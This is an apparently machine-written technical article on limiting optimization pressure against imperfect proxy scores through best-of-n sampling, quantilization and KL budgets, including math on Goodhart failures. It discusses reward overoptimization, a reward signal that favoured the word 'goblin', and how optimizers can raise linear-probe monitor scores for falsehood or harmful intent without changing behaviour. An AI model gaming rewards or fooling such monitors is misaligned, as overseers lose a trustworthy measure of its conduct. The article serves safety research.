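# Best-of-n sampling, early stopping and quantilization as budgets on optimization pressure

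## Proxy scores, probes and the base distribution

Best-of-n sampling, early stopping and quantilization are three ways to limit how hard a procedure pushes an AI system toward a high score on an imperfect measure. Such limits matter because designers can rarely measure what they want. The developers of a language model may want answers that are helpful and true, but an automatic procedure needs a number for every answer, and careful human checking is too expensive to provide them all. So the developers optimize a cheaper number, called the proxy score. The true reward is what they want, and researchers can measure it in experiments with an exact checker, human labels or a second model whose scores are treated as the truth.

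Schools face the same difficulty. They cannot directly measure how much their pupils learn, so they use test results. A teacher who drills test technique improves the results more than the learning, and a teacher who alters the marks improves the results without improving learning at all.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a language-model case in which a proxy score partly rewarded particular words rather than the intended tone. The company had trained its models with a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets its staff audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. After GPT-5.1's launch, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often than before, and the habit spread to conversations in which nobody had selected the Nerdy style.

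### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later, better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

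*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can go wrong, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives some everyday examples. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the error in that score, so a basketball coach who recruits on height alone gets a team that plays worse than its height would suggest. In extremal Goodhart, strong selection reaches outcomes unlike those in which the correlation between proxy and goal was observed, and the correlation may no longer hold there. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, like a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent manipulates the proxy for its own benefit, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India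 who bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of these, and a little algebra makes clear why. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that the expected true reward then rises in a straight line with the proxy score, with slope

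Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in true reward. A designer who trusts the proxy score will expect too much, but more optimization never lowers the true reward. Overoptimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the true reward falls, therefore requires noise with a differently shaped distribution or one of the other three mechanisms. This is also the case in which limiting optimization can help.

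Demski and Garrabrant also warn that the four kinds of Goodhart failure appear, roughly, at successively higher levels of optimization: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If that is right, a proxy's good behavior under light pressure is only weak evidence of how it will behave under heavy pressure.

### The base distribution and two ways to measure distance from it

A policy assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt, so a language model is a policy over texts. The base distribution, π₀, is the distribution of outputs before any optimization, usually that of the starting model. Optimization replaces π₀ with a new policy π that favours outputs with high proxy scores. Optimization pressure is how strongly π favours those outputs compared with π₀, and a budget is a limit on that pressure that the designers set in advance.

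The usual gauge of how far π lies from π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ).

To compute the divergence in nats, we divide each output x's new probability by its old one, take the natural logarithm, and average the results using the new policy's probabilities. For example, suppose a model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and training moves it to 90% "yes" and 10% "no". "Yes" is now 1.8 times as likely and "no" 0.2 times as likely, so the divergence is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric, and moving from 90/10 back to 50/50 gives a divergence of about 0.51 nats.

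OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization a procedure has done, and gives a case in which it is easy to interpret. If someone draws outputs from the base distribution until one lands in a chosen subset, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's base probability. This is about 0.69 nats (ln 2) for a subset with a base probability of one half, and about 4.6 nats for one with a base probability of one per cent.

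The quantity inside the logarithm, π(x)/π₀(x), is called the density ratio. It is how many times more likely an output is under the optimized policy than under the base distribution. Because KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, an enormous ratio on one rare output can add very little to the total. For example, if a policy raises an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales everything else down proportionally, the density ratio for that output is 10,000. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, less than a quarter of the KL divergence in the yes-or-no example. The policy that samples only from half of the distribution has a KL divergence more than eight times as large, yet it makes no output more than twice as likely.

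If the rare output is a disaster, the density ratio is the quantity to limit. A cap on it limits how much likelier any single disaster can become. It also caps the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio and so cannot exceed the largest logarithm. A KL limit does not cap the density ratio in the same way, because the rarer an output is under the base distribution, the larger the ratio the limit allows. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that, as a consequence, when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, so that extreme errors are not vanishingly rare, a policy can do extremely well on the penalized score and earn no more true reward than the base distribution.

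Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across different algorithms, though it gives clean trends within any one of them. They point out that a change to a policy can add KL without affecting either the proxy score or the true reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal within a small KL budget.

### Linear probes

Many proxy scores come from a reward model, a large network trained to predict human preferences. A probe is a far smaller classifier that takes another network's internal activations, the numbers that network computes on its way to an output, and returns a score for a concept such as falsehood or harmful intent. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to work on word embeddings in 2015. Its original purpose was to find out what information a network's representations contain.

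To train a probe for falsehood, researchers collect transcripts and label each one as containing a false statement or not. They run every transcript through the language model and record the activation vector h, typically a list of several thousand numbers, at one or more layers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses layer 20 and averages over all the tokens (word fragments) of the response except the last five, whereas *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses six layers spread through the model and fits a separate probe at each.

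The probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, which gives s = w·h + b. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) then converts s to a probability between 0 and 1. With a toy vector h = (1.5, 0.5), weights w = (2, −1) and constant b = −1, s is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82.

An optimizer adjusts w and b to reduce the average of ln(1 + e⁻ʸˢ) over the labelled transcripts, where y is +1 for a transcript with a falsehood and −1 for one without. In the toy case the loss is 0.20 if the transcript contains a falsehood and 1.70 if it does not, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The language model's own weights stay fixed. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far h lies along it.

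Researchers then test the probe on labelled examples held out from fitting. The standard summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) chose their probes mainly by AUROC in *Features as Rewards*, which uses probe outputs to train a language model.

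A high AUROC on held-out data shows that the activations contain information about the label and that the probe can extract it from examples like those in the test set. Probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets when the training and test examples came from the same source. But in *False Sense of Security* (2025), one probe for malicious requests had 98.8% accuracy on familiar data and 7.5% on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful prompts. Optimization tends to produce unfamiliar data, so a held-out test on the base distribution gives almost no evidence about extremal Goodhart.

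AUROC also averages over all pairs of examples, while an optimizer selects from the top of the ranking. Suppose half of a model's outputs are good and half are bad, and a probe ranks every good output above 99% of the bad ones but ranks the other 1% of bad outputs above everything else. Its AUROC is 0.99, but the highest-scoring 0.5% of all outputs are all bad, so choosing the highest-scoring of a thousand samples would almost certainly select a bad one.

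Real probes can show a milder version of this gap between separating groups and ranking individuals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined a probe that separated test prompts from deployment prompts in six models, with a peak AUROC above 0.70. Across individual prompts, the probe score correlated only weakly with a judge's rating of how much the model voiced awareness of being tested; the rank correlation stayed below 0.19.

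A good AUROC also doesn't show that the model uses the direction w. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe's accuracy carries no information about how the model produces its output. Finding that out requires intervening on the model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did so with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them by alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by influence on the model's True/False answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

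They then deleted features to see how the answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, against 1% for random features. Those probe-only deletions changed the probe's score far more, by a relative 0.24 against 0.05. So the probe's direction had some effect on the answers, but much of what changed the score had little to do with what changed the answer. An optimizer that can alter such features can easily raise the score, which is a form of causal Goodhart specific to probes.

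### Training on a score, and three budgets

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to build a score into a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop plainly: the model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update to the model makes high-rated responses likelier and low-rated ones less likely. To keep the result near the starting model, developers often add a KL penalty, so that training maximizes

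average score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The policy that maximizes this expression multiplies each output's base probability by e^(score/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.5, scoring one point higher than another output multiplies an output's probability relative to the other by about 7.4. Halving β raises that factor to about 55. The coefficient penalizes each nat of KL but doesn't limit the total, so a large enough gain in score can justify any amount of KL.

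When the score comes from a probe, the developers must also decide which network supplies the activations. Prasad and colleagues use a frozen copy of the model, whose weights do not change during training. Training can then change the copy's input text, but not the activations that a given text produces.

The three budgets restrict optimization pressure at different points. Best-of-n sampling limits the number of candidates by drawing n outputs from the base distribution and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. A quantilizer ranks the outputs in the base distribution by proxy score and samples only from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. Early stopping limits the length of training by ending it at the checkpoint where a held-out measure of the true reward is highest.

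Best-of-n sampling and quantilization leave the model's weights unchanged and select from outputs the base distribution already offers. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, such selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal Goodhart, while causal Goodhart requires an intervention, such as training. Early stopping also requires a way to measure the true reward, because designers need to find the point in training where it peaks. They can set n or q without measuring the true reward if they are willing to guess.

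## Formal results on best-of-n sampling and its KL cost

If no two outputs share a proxy score, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base distribution is ln n − (n−1)/n. This formula holds for any model, prompt and proxy score, so the divergence can be calculated from n alone before sampling.

### Deriving the formula

We start by replacing each output's score with its quantile u, the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. An output at u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the model would write for that prompt. This keeps the outputs in the same order, so best-of-n still selects the same one. If there are no ties, the quantile of a draw from the base distribution is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

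The winner's quantile lies below u only if all n draws lie below u, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since the base density is 1 everywhere, this is also the density ratio at quantile u. With n = 4, an output at the median becomes half as likely, one at u = 0.9 becomes 2.9 times as likely, and the best becomes four times as likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio under the new policy:

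KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n−1) · E[ln u].

The last term contains the mean logarithm of the winner's quantile, which is −1/n. (The probability that −ln u exceeds t is e⁻ⁿᵗ, so −ln u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/n.) Substituting gives

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

For large n, the KL divergence is almost one nat less than ln n. OpenAI points out that one might have guessed ln n, because taking the best of n is roughly like sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution. The divergence is lower because the best sample falls below the top 1/n about 37% of the time.

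| n | KL (nats) | Winner's mean quantile, n/(n+1) | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 | 4% | 4 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 | 15% | 16 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | 47% | 64 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.996 | 92% | 256 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.99998 | over 99.9% | 60,000 |

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling grows only logarithmically with n, so OpenAI considers the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization. In its work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same KL divergence.

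The largest density ratio, the factor by which the top-scoring output can become more likely, grows much faster than the KL divergence. Going from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 adds about 4 nats but multiplies this ratio by 60. The last column of the table therefore matters most for a rare disaster, and it rests on weaker assumptions than the KL formula. Best-of-n can select an output only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times the output's base probability. This bound holds with or without ties, even if an adversary designed the score. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same bound.

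The cap applies to a single selection and grows with each further one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, also analyse a blockwise version, which chooses among candidates for each block of text before going on to the next. They report that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with an n ten times smaller. If a model writes an answer in ten blocks and keeps the best of four candidates for each, the KL divergences add up to as much as 6.4 nats, about the same as choosing the best of 1,600 complete answers. The density ratios multiply, so the cap is 4¹⁰, or just over a million, compared with 1,600 for choosing among complete answers.

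A single batch of N samples with true-reward labels is enough to estimate how best-of-n would perform for every n up to N. OpenAI describes an estimator that considers every subset of size n. It weights each sample by the share of subsets in which that sample has the highest proxy score, then takes the weighted average of the true rewards. With ten samples and n = 4, the top-ranked sample has the highest score in 84 of the 210 subsets, and the second-ranked sample in 56. The estimates become noisy as n approaches N, because a few top samples then carry nearly all the weight.

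### Ties and the upper bound

Because a language model's outputs are discrete, the formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence rather than its exact value. An output with base probability p takes up an interval of quantiles of width p. The derivation lets the density ratio rise across that interval, but a single output has a single density ratio, the average over its interval. This averaging lowers the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove the bound by comparing the formula with the actual KL divergence interval by interval.

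*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a shorter proof that also covers outputs with tied scores. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which states that applying the same function to two random variables can't increase the KL divergence between their distributions. Equality holds when the score has a continuous distribution and uniquely identifies the output.

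Many earlier papers, including the one by Gao and colleagues, treated the formula as exact. The correction favours best-of-n, since the true KL divergence in those papers was no higher than the reported value.

The formula can greatly overestimate the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n returns the worse output only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of the better output approaches 1 and the KL divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps rising without limit.

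In general, the true KL divergence levels off at ln(1/ε), where ε is the combined base probability of the outputs that share the top score. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) also notes that many ties at the top score keep best-of-n close to the base distribution. Rounding a probe's probability to two decimals can easily create such ties. If a tenth of a model's answers get a rounded score of 1.00, the KL divergence never exceeds ln 10, or 2.3 nats. By n = 44, 99% of batches contain at least one of those answers, and further draws change almost nothing.

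The formula is usually accurate for long answers. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With δ at one in a billion and n = 1,000, the error is at most 0.002 nats. The formula can be much less accurate for short factual answers, where a few outputs hold most of the probability. They tested Gemma 9B IT, a small Google model, on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", scoring the answers by the model's own log-likelihood and, separately, by brevity. On these prompts, the formula was loose even at n of about 20.

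They also propose an estimator that uses the winner's base probability, ε, which a language model can supply:

(1−ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) · ln[(1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε].

The estimator treats the winner as the model's top-scoring output and everything below it as continuous. It is close to the old formula when nε is small and close to ln(1/ε) when nε is large, and it never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is still an upper bound on the true KL divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this, but they have not proved it.

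One of their test cases shows a risk of choosing n by monitoring the KL divergence. A model has five outputs, and the one with the highest score has a base probability of one in 10,000. The other four share the rest equally. As n grows, the KL divergence rises at first, then stays almost flat at about 1.4 nats because best-of-n almost always returns the best of the four common outputs. It rises again only when n is large enough for the samples to include the rare output. At n = 1,000, the rare output is selected nearly 10% of the time, about 950 times its base rate. A designer who had tested the system at n = 50 would probably never have seen it.

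### Win rate and the tilted distribution

Researchers often report the win rate, the probability that an output from the new policy outscores a fresh output from the base distribution, with a tie counting as half a win. For best-of-n without ties, the win rate is n/(n+1), because the comparison involves n+1 draws from the base distribution, each equally likely to score highest, and best-of-n has n of them. Beirami and colleagues prove that ties can only lower this figure. In their two-output example, the win rate never exceeds 75%.

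*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n has nearly the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence. The policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence multiplies base probabilities by a factor proportional to e^(cu), for some constant c. Best-of-n comes within one percentage point of that policy's win rate at every n. The gap is widest at n = 2, where the best possible win rate is 67.6% and best-of-n achieves 66.7%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also finds best-of-n optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, among methods that can only sample outputs and score them, though not for expected reward.

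Expected score is a different target, because it counts how much an output wins by. The policy with the highest expected score under a KL limit is the exponentially tilted distribution,

π_α(x) = π₀(x) · e^(α·s(x)) / Z,

where s(x) is the proxy score, Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and α is just large enough to use up the KL limit. It has the same form as the optimum of KL-penalized training, with α = 1/β. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that this optimum is unique. The reason is an identity that follows directly from the definition of KL divergence and holds for any policy π:

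α · (expected score under π) = KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln Z − KL(π ‖ π_α).

The first term on the right can't exceed the limit, ln Z is a constant, and the last term is zero only when π is the tilted distribution itself. The identity also implies that if a policy stays within the same KL limit and its expected score is g below the best possible, its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most α·g.

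The tilted distribution depends on the size of the score, while best-of-n depends only on rank. Best-of-n therefore picks the same winner from a probe's raw scores as from its probabilities, but tilting can give very different results. For two answers with raw scores of 2 and 6 (probabilities of 0.88 and 0.998), tilting on the raw score with α = 1 makes the second answer 55 times likelier relative to the first. Tilting on the probability makes it only 1.12 times likelier. Anyone who trains against a probe with a KL penalty has to choose between the two.

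Ignoring the size of the score can lower the expected score achieved at a given KL divergence, though. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs whose base probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns the best output 19% of the time and raises the probability of the middle output from 20% to 50%. The expected score rises from 0.086 to 0.239, with a KL divergence of 0.42 nats from the base distribution. A tilted distribution with the same KL divergence leaves the middle output at about 19%, raises the best to 34%, and achieves an expected score of 0.318.

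*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives the exact condition under which the two policies agree for a single continuous outcome. The density ratio of best-of-n, n·uⁿ⁻¹, is an exponential tilt with ln u as the score and α = n−1. The two policies therefore coincide exactly when the proxy score is an increasing linear function of ln u, which means that the score has a maximum and outputs fall short of it by exponentially distributed amounts. In a discrete version with d equally likely words, the KL divergence between the policies shrinks in proportion to 1/d².

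For long texts, best-of-n and the tilted distribution agree more generally. Yang and colleagues study a simplified model that generates m tokens independently, with a total score equal to the sum of the token scores. They set the KL limit at δ nats per token and let n = e^(mδ). As m grows, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero. Both policies produce texts with the same token frequencies. The base model produces such a text with probability roughly e^(−mδ), so finding one takes about e^(mδ) draws.

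Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models with memory, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens and the score adds up over neighbouring states. This brings the result closer to actual language models. A linear probe averaged over tokens fits this description, because each token's activations are a function of the tokens in its context. But the theorem describes what happens as the text grows while the context length stays fixed, and most answers are shorter than the model's context window.

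The required n is a bigger obstacle. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer needs about 22,000 samples and a 500-token answer about 5 × 10²¹. Dividing by the text length m also weakens the theorem, because the total divergence between the two policies could still grow, if more slowly than m. When the score is bounded, Mroueh bounds the total divergence for finite n. The bound shrinks like 1/√n, but its constant grows as the KL limit loosens.

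Numerical experiments by Yang and colleagues are more encouraging for ordinary values of n. With random distributions over more than 1,000 outputs, the total KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution stayed within 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, as in the three-output example above, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Best-of-n probably approximates the tilted distribution well when scores are spread smoothly over many outputs, and poorly when a few rare outputs score far above the rest.

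### Soft best-of-n sampling

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proposes approximating the tilted distribution using only samples and scores. It draws n outputs as before, but then picks output i at random with probability proportional to e^(sᵢ/λ), where sᵢ is the output's score. A lower temperature λ favours high scores more strongly. The method becomes ordinary best-of-n as λ falls to zero, and it returns the base distribution as λ grows without limit, because every draw becomes equally likely to be picked.

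If λ stays fixed while n grows, the method converges to the tilted distribution with α = 1/λ. For scores between 0 and 1, such as a probe's probabilities, the paper shows that

KL(tilted ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ ln(1 + sinh²(1/(2λ)) / n),

which shrinks like 1/n. No faster rate is possible in general. The constant depends heavily on the temperature. At λ = 0.25 the bound is 0.19 nats for n = 64 and 0.013 for n = 1,000. At λ = 0.1 it is still 1.9 nats for n = 1,000. A sharper tilt relies on rarer outputs, and the sampler has to find them first.

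*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on how far soft best-of-n moves from the base distribution. For scores between 0 and R, the bound is ln[n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−R/λ))]. It is easy to calculate but can be loose. When the scores are probabilities, with λ = 0.25 and n = 64, it gives 3.39 nats, more than the formula gives for ordinary best-of-64. The bound uses only the range of the scores, so it is the same whether the score favours common outputs or rare ones.

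Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) improve on this in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*. They prove that soft best-of-n never has a larger KL divergence from the base distribution than the tilted distribution it approximates, for any n and even with unbounded scores. They also give an upper bound on soft best-of-n's KL divergence that designers can estimate from the selection probabilities alone. The estimate is ln n minus the entropy of those probabilities, averaged over many batches. For example, a batch of four outputs with selection probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 contributes 0.45 nats. The average exceeds the KL divergence of the tilted distribution by at most ln 2, and a numerical search suggests that the true worst case is nearer 0.15 nats.

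Soft best-of-n therefore gives a designer two separate controls. The number of draws still caps the density ratio at n, because an output can't be selected without being drawn. The temperature caps the KL divergence for any number of draws, provided that the tilted distribution's own KL divergence is finite. With ordinary best-of-n, drawing more samples always increases optimization pressure unless ties prevent it.

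### The same cost for good and bad scores

The KL formula for best-of-n depends only on n, so choosing the best of 64 outputs gives a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the base distribution, however good or bad the proxy score is. If the score is a hash of the text, unrelated to quality, the expected true reward doesn't change. A perfect score puts the average winner above more than 98% of the base distribution in true quality, and a score that ranks outputs in exactly the wrong order puts it below more than 98%.

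When the proxy score and the true reward are jointly normal, the expected gain in true reward is the correlation between the two, times the standard deviation of the true reward, times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For n = 64 that maximum is about 2.34, so the expected gain with a perfect score is 2.34 standard deviations. If the score is instead the sum of the true reward and independent noise of equal variance, the correlation is 0.71 and the expected gain falls to 1.66 standard deviations. The formula for the KL cost gives the same value in both cases. Designers can estimate the correlation only with true-reward labels.

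A KL cost limits how much the expected true reward can change. Mroueh shows that if a reward has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its expected value can rise by at most σ·√(2·KL). Applying the same argument to the negative of the reward limits how far the reward can fall. At 3.17 nats the limit is 2.52σ, not far above the 2.34σ that best-of-n achieves with a perfect, normally distributed score. The guarantee depends on the tails of the true reward under the base distribution, so it provides little assurance when a rare output can be catastrophically bad.

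Policies with equal KL can also behave differently, as Gao and colleagues warned. Gui and colleagues found an example when they trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on dialogue and summarization. Two common methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers could match the win rate of a model trained to imitate best-of-8, but they nearly doubled the average length of the answers. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these differences in length. Gui and colleagues also warn that training against an estimated KL may teach a model to exploit errors in the estimate. Best-of-n avoids this problem because limiting its KL divergence doesn't require estimating it.

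## Formal results on quantilization

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, as ranked by the proxy score, so no output can be more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Taylor was concerned about systems whose stated goal leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market but doesn't include avoiding a crash.

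A commenter on Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) compares quantilization to hiring a teacher. A school could choose the applicant with the best test results, but that applicant may well have altered the marks. It could instead pick at random from everyone above some threshold, which works if only a limited amount of the performance in the pool is faked.

### The definition, including ties

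To build a quantilizer, we sort the outputs by proxy score and work down from the top until their combined base probability reaches q. The output at which this happens is the threshold. The new probabilities are

- Q(x) = π₀(x)/q for outputs above the threshold,
- Q(x) = whatever probability is left over, for the output at the threshold,
- Q(x) = 0 for outputs below it.

Suppose a model has four possible outputs, A to D from highest score to lowest, with base probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%. With q = 0.2, A rises to 25% and B to 50%. C gets the remaining 25%, so its probability doesn't change, and D drops to 0%.

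If B and C have the same score, the rule needs a way to split the 75% probability between them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, follows Taylor in ordering tied outputs arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits the probability in base proportions, which gives B about 21% and C about 54%. Under either convention, no density ratio exceeds 1/q, which is 5 here.

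At q = 1, the quantilizer is the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to outputs that the base distribution can produce. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is ln(1/q) when the cutoff falls exactly between two outputs, and less when the cutoff splits an output. In the example without ties, the divergence is 1.21 nats, less than ln(1/q) = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats.

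### The cost guarantee

Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, such as the damage an output does that the proxy score misses. The designers don't need to know what c is. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution:

Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ (π₀(x)/q)·c(x) = (1/q) · Σ π₀(x)·c(x).

The first step holds if Q(x) never exceeds π₀(x)/q. Above the threshold the two are equal, and below it Q(x) is zero. The threshold output gets the leftover probability. This is at most its own π₀(x)/q, because the outputs down to and including it have a combined base probability of at least q, so their values of π₀(x)/q sum to at least 1.

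If the base distribution produces a disaster once in a million outputs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces one at most once in 10,000 outputs. It reaches this rate when every disaster lies in the top 1%.

The same bound gives a guarantee about the true reward. Suppose the true reward is the proxy score minus c, and c averages k under the base distribution. Then the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

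(its expected proxy score) − k/q.

Lowering q raises the first term but makes the second worse. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k). With k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1, which guarantees a true reward of 0.90. At q = 0.01 the guarantee falls to 0.495, the same as for the base distribution without selection. At q = 0.001 it is about −4.

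*When to use quantilization* concludes that if the proxy score barely varies, copying the base distribution gives the best guarantee, because moving away from it adds risk and barely raises the score. If k is zero, one can maximize freely among the outputs that the base distribution can produce. For any other k, maximizing would give the best guarantee only if the expected score rose faster than 1/q as q shrank, a case Carey calls pathological.

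### No rule with the same guarantee scores higher

Taylor also proved that no policy has a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer if its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every non-negative cost function.

The proof starts with a cost c that is 1 for a single output x and 0 for all others. The expected cost is then the probability of x, so the policy may not make x more than 1/q times as likely as it is under π₀. Since this works for any output, the guarantee caps the probability of each one at π₀(x)/q. The policy with the highest expected score under those caps fills the best output to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is the definition of a quantilizer.

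If a policy gives any probability to an action the base distribution never takes, there is no guaranteed limit on its expected loss, because all of the loss could come from that action. Carey points out that this affects many methods that mix imitation with optimization. If a method adds an imitation term to the score and picks the action with the highest total from a continuous range, that action has a base probability of zero, and its loss could be unlimited.

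A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, because ordinary training with a KL penalty already keeps a policy near a trusted one. The theorem is suited to a designer who can specify a safe policy but knows nothing about the cost except that it is never negative.

Designers who know that the score's errors are concentrated at the very top of the ranking can do better than a quantilizer by excluding the top outputs. In the earlier example of a probe with an AUROC of 0.99, the highest-scoring 0.5% of outputs were all bad. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would pick one of those 5% of the time, while skipping the top 1% and sampling from the next 9% would never do so. A quantilizer keeps the top outputs because its guarantee has to hold wherever the harmful outputs fall in the ranking.

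### Approximating a quantilizer with a language model

Sampling can approximate quantilization for a language model, whose possible outputs are too numerous to sort. The procedure is to draw N outputs for the prompt, keep the qN with the highest proxy scores, and pick one of those at random. With N = 100 and q = 0.1, it picks at random from the ten highest-scoring outputs.

This procedure has exactly the same cost guarantee as the ideal quantilizer, even for small N. If it keeps K of the N outputs, those K cost no more in total than all N, because no cost is negative. The expected total cost of all N is N times the base average, and a random pick from the K kept outputs costs, on average, 1/K of their total. The expected cost of the pick is therefore at most N/K times the base average, and N/K is 1/q.

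When K = 1, the procedure is best-of-n sampling and the factor is n. So for any non-negative cost, the expected cost under best-of-n is at most n times the expected cost under the base distribution.

Small samples lower the proxy score somewhat. When the pick is chosen at random from the best K of N draws, its mean quantile is 1 − (K+1)/(2(N+1)). Best-of-10 has a mean quantile of 0.909, choosing from the best ten of 100 gives 0.946, and the ideal quantilizer with q = 0.1 reaches 0.95. All three have a cost factor of 10. Most of the gain comes from the first hundred draws, so there is little reason to draw thousands at this q.

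### Quantilizers and best-of-n compared

Whether a quantilizer or best-of-n scores higher depends on what the designer holds fixed. If both may make an output at most n times likelier, the quantilizer has q = 1/n and a mean quantile of 1 − 1/(2n), compared with n/(n+1) for best-of-n. For large n, the quantilizer's average distance from the top of the ranking is about half that of best-of-n. If both must have the same KL divergence, best-of-n scores higher. The table compares best-of-16 with two quantilizers, one with the same largest density ratio and one with the same KL divergence.

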